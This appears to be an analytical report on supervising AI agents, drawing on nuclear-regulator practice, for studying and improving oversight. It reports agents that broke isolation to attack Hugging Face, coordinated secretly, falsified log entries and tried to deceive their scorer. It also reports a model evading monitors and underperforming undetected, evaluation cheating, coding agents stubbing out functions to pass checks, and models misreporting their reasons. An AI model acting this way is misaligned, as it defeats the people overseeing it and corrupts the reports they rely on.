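OpenAI intended its ExploitGym agents to work separately, in isolated virtual computers with no access to the public internet. From 11 to 13 July, agents from these tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

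Staff had seen several signs of trouble:

- In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed that service. Responders found the next day that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

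According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A further alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

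OpenAI's tools had detected unusual activity three weeks earlier, and the responders had correctly identified its source. They may have seen it only as a side effect of testing a hacking model, but it was also evidence that the agents had stopped doing the work staff had specified. Another team had the information that could have corrected them. A licensee's supervisor who found two contractors' crews secretly passing notes would want to know what the notes said, even if nothing had broken yet.

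OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Only OpenAI has given an account of what its staff knew. Wijk and colleagues examined how the agents behaved, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

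OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring to training and evaluation runs. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. It is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, to whom, and who may stop the work. It says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved the monitors knowing how this incident happened, so this is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one.

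### Four ways to watch agents at work

A developer could have a person approve every step, which gives the most control but soon becomes impractical. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents took one action a minute and a person needed ten seconds to judge it, the company would need 5,000 people reviewing at all times. Reviewers would also get bored and start approving actions without checking them. Human approval makes more sense for a small number of actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting training data or changing a reward.

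Sampling needs far fewer people. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents that week. If the total was 40,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 3 per cent, and a random sample of 100 would have had about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. On the first evening, though, only about 50 agents had found the board, and a sample of that size would probably have missed them all. Somebody also has to read the sample promptly. Each record was extremely long, so a reader could easily miss the relevant part.

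Automated monitoring solves the problem of volume by having another model read everything. Chen and colleagues used it to check 1,601 runs and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Nobody knows how many cheats the monitor missed, so 2.4 per cent is a minimum.

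Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 long records and six days at OpenAI, so they too relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. This was probably unavoidable at that scale, but it means that even an outside investigation can depend on the kind of system it is investigating.

Monitors can read a model's actions, its written reasoning or both. The reasoning was unusually revealing in July, when many agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents wanted to disguise their reasoning. The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries, apparently tests, in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. In those records, the reasoning was a better guide to what had happened than some of the recorded actions. OpenAI says that none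 of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found.

Even so, readers can disagree about what it shows. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

### Why Astra's reasoning is less useful to a supervisor

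GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, makes this kind of supervision harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model in September, says that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in tests, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

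OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text. Evasion may therefore be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model that has to work through a long problem in writing leaves more for a monitor to find. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

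The reduced visibility also appears on OpenAI's standard evaluations, not only on tests that encourage evasion, according to the model's system card as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. If the monitor relies partly on the written reasoning, a model that writes less incriminating text will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. Astra may well behave better, but a supervisor cannot tell from the number of flags alone how much of the fall reflects that.

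The trend may continue. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between one written word and the next. Experts who spoke to Fortune for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor.

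A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning should therefore check how much a reader can still learn from the reasoning of each new model. OpenAI measures this and has concluded that it needs ways to audit a model that do not depend on the chain of thought.

### When a developer could relax its supervision

ONR lets a licensee match its supervision to the risk of the work and to the contractor's capabilities and track record. The licensee may supervise less if it judges the contractor's arrangements for safety and quality to be adequate, and it should give a contractor only work it has assessed the contractor as competent to do. These rules suit a contractor with a long track record, such as a firm that has made pumps for thirty years. They are harder to apply to an AI model, because its developer may replace it every few months with a new one that has no track record.

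The old model's record is a poor substitute for evidence about the new one. The model that drove the July incident was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a much smaller part. OpenAI also found that one of the first model's training runs had made it more likely to probe systems that were out of bounds, so a good record from early in that run would have been misleading by the end.

Agents can at least build a record quickly. A developer needs about 30,000 clean tasks to put the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of serious failures at one in 10,000, by the same formula as for a random sample of changes. Thousands of agents might finish those in a few days. But "clean" means only that the supervisor saw nothing wrong, so if monitoring catches only half of the serious failures, the developer needs 60,000 tasks. Monitoring probably catches a smaller share when a model's reasoning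 is less informative, and the developer may not know how much smaller.

The 30,000 tasks also have to resemble the work that the model will do with less supervision. A perfect record of tidying charts is almost no evidence of how the model would handle a change to the reward code. The developer should therefore return to full supervision with each new model and relax it separately for each kind of work, starting with work where mistakes are easy to find and undo.

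Testing a model before it starts work can shorten that period. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone may use it internally. Running the new model on tasks that staff have already checked, as in the simulation of coding tasks, is like asking a contractor for a trial piece of work. The main danger is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is worth taking seriously because Astra can underperform undetected when instructed to.

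ONR's interest in the contractor's arrangements suggests that a developer could also look for evidence in how its models are made. An in-house model has no management system of its own, but the developer reuses its training and testing process from one model to the next, so the process can have a track record even if the model does not. Before each new model starts work, staff could write down how often they expect it to break rules or misreport results, then compare the prediction with what happens. If the predictions are roughly right for several models in a row, the developer has some reason to trust its tests. If they are badly wrong, it should stop relying on the tests until it knows why.

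The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR wants a root cause investigation to establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the faulty behaviour and whether the planned fixes would deal with the cause. A developer that cannot answer those questions does not know whether its next model will have the same fault, so it has no basis for supervising that model less.

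## Accepting work that staff did not do and may not fully understand

Somebody has to decide whether to accept an agent's finished work, however closely staff supervised it. ONR expects the intelligent customer to confirm that contracted work is complete and meets the technical specification before formally accepting it. The licensee may bring in experts to help check the work, but it still makes the decision.

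A developer's staff can check agents' work in four main ways: read it, test what it produces, have somebody else do the same job separately, or ask another AI system to review it. One example of work they might check is the reward change described earlier, in which an agent made a model lose points for asking questions.

| Route | What it involves for the reward change | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
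|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Going through the new reward code line by line | About an hour for 400 lines, from someone who knows the pipeline | Effects that appear only in training |
| Testing | Training the model, then counting its questions and mistakes | Computing time, and the effort of writing good tests | Anything nobody thought to test, such as overnight work |
| Independent repetition | Having a second team build its own version from the same specification | Roughly the price of doing the job twice | Faults in the specification that both teams received |
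| Review by another AI system | Giving the code to a second model and telling it to find faults | A few minutes and very little money | Faults that both models are prone to overlook |

### Reading a million lines

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code depends on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using about 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

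The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the rewrite added 1,009,272 lines. At an illustrative 400 lines an hour, an engineer would need about 2,520 hours to read the added lines, or 229 hours for each of the 11 days. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, which would take an engineer more than three hours to read.

Reading every line would still have been possible, since ten engineers each reading six hours a day could have finished in about two months. But Sumner estimates that writing the new version by hand would have taken three engineers a year, or roughly 660 working days, and reading it all would take about 420. Most of the saving in labour would disappear. If careful reading goes at 200 lines an hour instead of 400, it would take longer than writing the code by hand.

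Staff also learn less from reading work than they used to. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers of academic papers have long treated clear and thorough writing as a sign of careful work, but that it no longer is one because AI has made good prose easy to produce. The same is probably true of tidy code with helpful comments. During the Bun project, long explanations were even a warning sign. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and began adding long comments to justify their workarounds. He then told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it.

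### How Sumner accepted the rewrite

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which could run unchanged against the new version because they are written in a third language, TypeScript. On one type of Linux, they make almost 1.4 million checks. The agents worked through the failures until every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running.

Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change before it went in. He read a lot of the new code himself, alongside the old, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two. When a fault kept recurring, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He then merged the new version but did not yet consider it ready for general release.

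The results appear good. Claude Code has used the new version since June 2026, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy on his computer. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, says the next release of Bun fixes 128 bugs. He also reports 19 known regressions, where the rewrite broke something that used to work. The team has since fixed them all.

Those 19 faults had got past the tests, the AI reviewers and his own reading. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line carried out a check and also did necessary work. In Zig the line always runs, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of the version users receive, so the feature worked for developers and broke for some users. Reading the two versions side by side would not have helped much, because the lines are almost identical.

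ONR recognises comparison with an existing, proven design as a way to verify a new one, but wants an extremely rigorous process if it is the only method. Bun had a proven design to compare the rewrite with, and Sumner, who accepted the rewrite, had written the first version of Bun. He also kept the new code as close as he could to the old so that his team would still understand it. A developer accepting a new reward signal usually has no earlier version that does the same job, and may have nobody who knows the pipeline as well as Sumner knows Bun.

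### What happens to reviewers when output triples

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal for engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which somebody normally reviews before it is merged. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

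He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. This avoids crediting AI with the higher productivity that early users already had. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. Their main estimate is that, at the level of use in April 2026, AI raised output to about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. The average developer's output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but some of that increase reflects changes that affected the whole company. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use it.

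The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. People approved about half of all pull requests without commenting.

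The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew substantially. If the shares and the volume start from about the same date, then for every 100 pull requests before the goal, 11 had no human review and 39 had a written comment. By the end there were 310, of which about 99 had no human review and 65 had a written comment. The number of pull requests that people commented on therefore grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of attention, and the extra work was left to AI systems or approved without comment.

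None of this visibly harmed the code. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick fix. Perhaps much of the old reviewing had found little. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss incidents and maintenance problems, so they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The researchers also consider the company close to an ideal case because it had generous budgets and many new projects.

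A reviewer can approve a change without comment after an hour of careful reading or two seconds of scrolling. An inspector at a frontier developer should therefore ask what share of changes reviewers commented on or rejected, as well as what share they approved, because comments and rejections are better evidence of whether reviewers are doing their job.

### What the original researchers knew

A person who has done the same work independently can judge it much better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

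The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Another run on one of the questions using GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

ONR distinguishes verification, which confirms that each stage of a design meets the requirements from the previous stage, from validation, which confirms that the design achieves its overall intent. Rerunning the agents' code might well have verified their results, but it would not have shown that the results failed to answer the question.

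One of the questions was how to detect a change in the data reaching one kind of prediction model. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". He also saw that some of the work repeated earlier papers. Both sets of authors recognised the agents' hypotheses as similar to their own first ideas. The agents had dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small experiments. Someone who has spent months on a question is likely to know that an early failure is a poor reason to stop.

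Many of these criticisms did not require inside knowledge, since AI reviewers that had never worked on the questions also raised them. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The authors knew which faults were fatal, but the AI reviews mixed these with trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. When one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

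The evidence covers only two papers, and the authors knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Both submissions were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognise good work or reject everything. Even so, the authors' advantage came largely from what ONR lists as design knowledge, especially knowledge of the earlier research and the alternatives. Staff at a developer would need the same knowledge to reject an agent's report that no reward setting reduces questions without harming the model's work.

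A developer can't have its staff spend months repeating every project, but a small team could occasionally repeat one without seeing the agents' version, which would also keep the team in practice. Smaller pieces of work take less time to repeat. For example, a second team could write its own classifier for irreversible actions and run it and the original on the same thousand examples. Each disagreement would reveal a mistake in one of them. However, if the specification wrongly treats sending an email as reversible, both classifiers will make that mistake and the comparison won't reveal it.

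### A second AI system with the same blind spots

Review by another AI system costs so little that a developer can apply it to every change. In the Bun project, the reviewing copies of Claude saw only the change, without the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one example Sumner gives, they caught code that handed memory to a library to release later, but also released it immediately. The code compiled without errors and looked plausible, but it could have crashed the program.

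A fresh copy has not read the author's reasoning, so nothing in that reasoning can mislead it. But the two copies have the same training, and they may have the same gaps. Suppose that the AI system that makes a change overlooks a certain kind of fault with probability p, and that the AI reviewer also overlooks it with probability p. If r is the correlation between their errors, then:

probability that both miss it = p² + r·p(1 − p)

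The first term is the probability that two independent reviewers both miss a fault, and the second is the extra risk from shared blind spots. If each misses a fault 10 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both miss it 1 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 1, both miss it 10 per cent of the time, and the second review catches nothing the first missed.

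Adding more copies helps less than one might expect. In a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial), some faults are hard for every copy to see and others are easy. With a correlation of 0.5, ten copies would all miss a fault about 1.3 per cent of the time, which is still worse than two independent reviewers.

A mediocre human reviewer can therefore be more valuable than she seems. If her errors are independent of the AI system's, she can miss 55 per cent of the faults and still be as useful as a second AI system that misses 10 per cent but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's. In practice her errors will be somewhat correlated with the system's, because some faults are hard for anyone to find.

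The best available measurements come from scientific peer review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The overlap between reviewers, meaning that they made the same criticism of the same part of a paper, was 20.9 per cent for two AI reviewers, 3.4 per cent for two humans, and 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI. A panel of three AI reviewers picked out 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel did, but shared only 46.3 per cent of the human panel's specific criticisms. These figures cover the points that reviewers raised, not the faults they missed, so they do not give a value for r. They suggest, however, that a panel of AI reviewers is less varied than a human panel of the same size.

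The AI reviews were also often useful. When they raised a point that no human reviewer had, it was correct 81.8 per cent of the time. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports similarly mixed opinions in a survey from a large AI conference. Of the respondents, 53.9 per cent found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4 per cent thought they missed points that a human would probably have caught, and only 14 per cent disagreed.

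A developer can measure how correlated its own reviewers' errors are. Staff could plant 200 faults in copies of the pipeline and record which ones each AI reviewer misses. If two reviewers each miss 20 and their errors are unrelated, they should have about two misses in common. If they have 11 in common, the correlation is 0.5. People should choose the faults, because a model would tend to plant the kinds it already recognises. Planted faults may still be easier to find than natural ones, so the results would probably overstate how well the reviewers perform.

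### The case for relying on tests alone

A developer could object that staff need not understand the work if it passes demanding tests. Medicine provides a good precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and researchers still argue about how general anaesthetics produce unconsciousness. Regulators approve drugs mainly because trials show that the benefits outweigh the harms, and they do not require an explanation of how the drugs work.

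A partial explanation can also be dangerous. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. The reasoning was sensible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats. But when a trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. The doctors understood only part of how the drugs worked, and that made them overconfident.

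The argument is even stronger for AI models, since even people who understand the whole training pipeline have to test the finished model. Human judgement is also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a leading AI conference sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. A test applies the same standard to every change, whether a person or an AI made it. Developers can repeat it for each new version, and it remains after the engineer who wrote it has resigned. Bun shows that this approach can work on a large scale, since its tests did far more of the checking than any person did.

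On this view, money spent teaching staff how a model came about would do more good if the developer spent it on better tests. This is probably right for work where a good test exists and a failure does little harm.

### Why a model is harder to test than a drug

An AI model can sometimes recognise a test, and it may then behave differently. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated, partly because hiding this from capable models is becoming infeasible. In June 2026 METR reported cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its evaluations, and did not regard the resulting figures as robust. If a model can raise its score without the ability the test is meant to measure, a better score is weak evidence of better work. The test itself may also be flawed, as OpenAI's hacking test was.

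The heart drugs show that tests, like explanations, can mislead. Doctors had been measuring irregular heartbeats when what mattered was whether patients lived, and the trial settled the question because it counted deaths. Many tests of AI models also measure a substitute for the outcome that matters. For example, a developer can measure how often a model asks before deleting a folder in a simulated office, but it wants to know what the model will do over months in thousands of real offices.

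Drug regulators, too, supplement trials with other checks. They want laboratory and animal studies before a drug is tested in people, and they continue to look for rare harms after approval. They also inspect factories and expect the manufacturer to control how it makes each batch. A company that changed its manufacturing process and could not say what had changed would have trouble persuading a regulator that the old trial still applied. Frontier AI developers change their training pipelines constantly, so inspecting those pipelines, as regulators inspect factories, is especially important.

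### ONR's two kinds of evidence for software

ONR already has a way of judging software that it cannot fully prove correct. It also applies the method to devices that a plant buys off the shelf, where the buyer may know little about how the maker wrote the software inside. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*, sets out the two kinds of evidence involved. ("COTS" stands for "commercial off-the-shelf".)

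Production excellence means showing that every aspect of production was excellent, from the initial specification to the installed and commissioned system. Independent confidence-building measures are assessments of the software by independent people using techniques "diverse from production". EDF Energy (2012) planned to use both in a reactor safety report, and included statistical testing, in which engineers run the software on many representative cases.

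The current guidance is ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which is technically unchanged from the previous edition. ONR did not write it with AI agents in mind, and its next major review is due in December 2026. For a training pipeline that agents built, the two kinds of evidence might look like this.

| Part of the work | Evidence of production excellence | Independent confidence-building measure |
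|---|---|---|
| Specification | A purpose, forbidden methods and limits for acceptance, all dated before the work began | People outside the project look for results that would pass but that they would still reject |
| Experiments | A record of every version the agents tried, including the failures | A separate team repeats the most important result by another method |
| Code | A record of which model wrote each part, what reviewed it and which parts a person read | People read a random sample, and all code that affects rewards or safety training |
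| Tests | Results showing that the tests catch planted faults | New tests that the agents have never seen |
| Finished model | Confirmation that the tested version is the one for release | Statistical testing on tasks that resemble real use |

A developer would still have to keep the production record when test results were good, because ONR's approach calls for both kinds of evidence. The record would also have to cover the agents, just as a factory's quality system covers the condition of its machines. The developer would need to know which version of a model did the work, with which instructions and permissions, and how well that version had performed on similar jobs.

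The hardest requirement to meet is probably that the independent measures be diverse from production. If Claude wrote the code, a review by another copy of Claude is useful evidence about production, but it is hardly independent. An outside auditor who relied on Claude would have the same problem. A model from another company would be better, although it may have learned from much of the same material. At least some of the checking would have to come from people, or from methods that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as repeating a training run without the change.

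Statistical testing is also easier for a reactor's protection software than for a model. Engineers can describe the temperatures and pressures that the software may encounter and draw test cases from that range. Nobody can list what a model's users will ask for next year. A developer could draw cases from recent use, but it would have to keep updating them, and the results would be weak evidence about new uses.

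The full acceptance process would be excessive for a minor change, such as to the colour of a chart. A developer could reserve it for changes to rewards, safety training and the tests themselves.

Bun would do fairly well on production. Sumner wrote detailed rules for the translation, tried them on three files before applying them to the other 1,445, and kept a record of thousands of small changes. The independent evidence is weaker because the reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code. After the merge, his team ran automatically generated inputs through parts of the program 100 billion times. This is closer to what ONR has in mind because it does not depend on anyone thinking of the right test.

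The agents used the list of failing tests as their list of jobs, and kept changing the code until nothing on it failed. The original tests existed before the agents started, so they would have been excellent independent evidence if the agents had not worked from them. Instead, a pass showed that the agents had dealt with every problem the tests could detect, but was much weaker evidence that the code had no other problems. A developer that wants independent evidence from its tests should withhold some of them from the agents until the work is finished.

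## Keeping the knowledge when AI systems hold it

Withholding tests from the agents helps only if someone on staff knows enough to write good ones. A developer that gives its design work to agents therefore has to decide where to keep its knowledge of the design. It could leave that knowledge with the AI systems, so that people still make the decisions but ask an agent when they need to know why something was designed the way it was.

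### An AI system as the memory of the design

ONR wants design knowledge to be "practically and easily available" to the licensee until the plant is decommissioned. An agent is very good at providing that access. Suppose an engineer wants to know, late on a Sunday, why a reward penalises the model for asking questions except when an action is irreversible. The person who approved the exception has left, but an agent can search two years of proposals, test results and messages and reply within a minute.

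According to the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide from the British nuclear industry, some nuclear site licensees record structured interviews with long-serving staff before they leave, though short notice periods can make this impossible. A developer can get a fuller record at almost no cost by having every AI agent write down its reasons at the end of each task.

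But ONR also wants the knowledge to be "validated and controlled". An agent writes a new answer each time, so two engineers who ask it the same question may get different answers, whereas they would see the same information if they opened a drawing. Nobody has checked the agent's answers before the engineers read them.

The agent may also fill a gap in the records with a sensible guess. It might tell the engineer that the exception protects users from losing data, when the real reason was a contract that promised one customer a confirmation before every deletion. An engineer who believed the guess could add automatic backups, remove the exception and break the contract.

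The developer should therefore treat the original records as its design knowledge, and the agent as an index to them. Each of the agent's answers should link to a dated record. If there is no record, the agent should report that and label anything else it says as a guess.

### Whether models can explain their own choices

An agent's own account of its reasons would be a useful record if it were reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions and included a hint about the answer in some of the prompts. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

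In January 2026 William Walden extended the experiment by asking models directly about unusual content in their prompts. Some denied relying on hints that they had demonstrably used, which is worse than not mentioning them.

These results may make models look worse than they are. The hints were so simple that a model could use them without any written reasoning. When METR made the hints harder to use in August 2025, models nearly always wrote about them. Models also have some knowledge of their own preferences. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options such as flats, using randomly chosen weights for features like light and quiet. The models could then describe those weights fairly accurately without having been told them, and further training improved their descriptions.

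An agent's account is therefore probably more reliable for choices that took a lot of written work, such as comparing three sizes of penalty, than for quick choices, such as classing an email as something the user can take back. People also tend not to document the quick choices. In all of these experiments, a model explains its own behaviour rather than a change that an earlier model made.

### Testing the memory with known answers

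A developer can test how good its AI memory is with questions whose answers are already known. People who took part in past decisions would write 100 questions and take the answers from original records, such as test results and messages from the time. They should avoid summaries that agents wrote later, since those may contain the mistakes the test is meant to detect. They should also keep the answers where the agents can't find them.

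The records would contain the answers to 80 of the questions. The correct reply to the other 20 would be that nobody recorded the reason. Some of those 20 should rest on a false premise. For example, an engineer might ask why the team rejected a penalty of 0.07 when nobody had ever tried that value.

Staff should score questions whose answers are in the records separately from those whose answers are not. If there are 80 of the first kind and 20 of the second, a system that answers all 80 correctly but invents a reason for 10 of the 20 scores 90 per cent overall, even though it makes something up half the time when the records don't contain the answer. Inventing reasons is the more dangerous fault, because engineers are most likely to ask about poorly documented decisions.

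The developer should also ask the staff who were there the same questions. If they misremember a third of the answers, an AI system that gets a tenth wrong is an improvement, provided that people check its sources before they act. The developer should repeat the test with new questions whenever the model changes.

### When the model becomes unavailable

A developer needs the same kind of contingency plan for its AI systems that ONR wants for responsible designers, because a takeover can cut off access to either. Cursor makes a code editor in which programmers can use models from several companies. SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, bought Cursor. OpenAI then announced, in August 2026, that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

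Cursor's customers, who had about 11 weeks' notice, stand to lose OpenAI's models inside the editor, but they keep their code and can use other models there. This would be annoying for a company whose engineers understood their code, and much more serious for one that had relied on one of those models to explain it.

New models can become unavailable too. Claude Fable 5 was suspended after its launch in June 2026, and anyone who had moved work to it had to wait or use something else.

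A frontier developer with its own models is less at risk from takeovers and suppliers, but it may still retire a model that is expensive to run or restrict one that it no longer trusts. As part of its contingency plan, the developer should keep the records in a form that people and other models can read, name a replacement model, and give that model the test of known answers before anything goes wrong.

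Suppose the usual model scores 95 per cent and the replacement scores 60 with the same records. The replacement may be worse at searching. But if the usual model was trained on the company's code and messages, some of its answers may have come from that training rather than the records. The developer would lose that knowledge along with the model, so staff should find the answers missing from the records and write them down while the model is still available.

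### Two weeks without agents

A replacement model doesn't help if the developer has to stop using all its agents at once, which OpenAI's pauses during 2026 show is plausible. The most direct way to find out what staff could still do without the agents is to switch them off for two weeks.

Two weeks without the agents is a modest test by nuclear standards. ONR asks for a formal risk assessment only when somebody is away for more than four weeks.

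The exercise should cover only development work, so monitors and filters that protect the public should stay on. Staff could use search tools, compilers and logs, but no AI system that writes or explains code. Nobody should expect them to produce as much as usual. The following tasks would instead test whether they can still control the pipeline.

| Task | Time allowed | What success looks like |
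|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run and restart it (essential) | 4 hours | The run resumes with the right data and settings |
| Undo one randomly chosen change made by an agent (essential) | 1 day | The change is gone, and staff predicted the side effects |
| Find a fault planted in the reward code (essential) | 3 days | Staff find it and work out which training it affected |
| Approve or reject five proposed changes | 2 days | The decisions and reasons satisfy outside experts |
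| Write a test for a new kind of misbehaviour | 4 days | The test catches examples that its authors had not seen |
| Trace a complaint about the model to its cause | 5 days | Staff have evidence for the cause and a way to check it |

Each task would earn two points if staff finish it in time and one if they take up to twice as long. A task that only one person can do would earn just one point, since that person might resign. To pass, a team would need full marks on the essential tasks and at least nine of the 12 points overall. These thresholds are judgements, but the developer should set them before the exercise so that it can't lower them afterwards.

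Staff might fail even though they knew what to do, because their tools had come to depend on agents. For example, the logs might be too long for anyone to read. Better tools would fix that. If staff ran out of time, the team is probably too small. If they had the time and the tools but didn't know where to look, the developer has lost working knowledge of that part of the pipeline. It should then stop giving agents more work there until staff can pass.

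Teams would probably prepare by studying their own pipeline in the weeks before the test. That would make the results look somewhat better than normal, but they would also learn something useful. A developer could limit the cost by testing one team at a time.

### Whether people lose skills when they delegate

One exercise shows what staff can do now, but their ability in two years will depend on how they work in the meantime. There is some evidence that relying on AI weakens people's skills.

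Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior programmers. All used a Python library that was new to them, and half had an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the group without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

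Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write most of the code generally scored below 40 per cent, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65 per cent or more. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these ways of working, so keener learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations. The trial also covered only one short task with a chat assistant, and it measured how people learn a new skill, so it does not show whether experts lose skills they already have.

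The best-known evidence on experts comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during examinations. The study compared examinations done without the system in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

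Before exposure to AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards the rate was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This suggests that even very experienced people can get worse within months, but the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may explain some of the fall.

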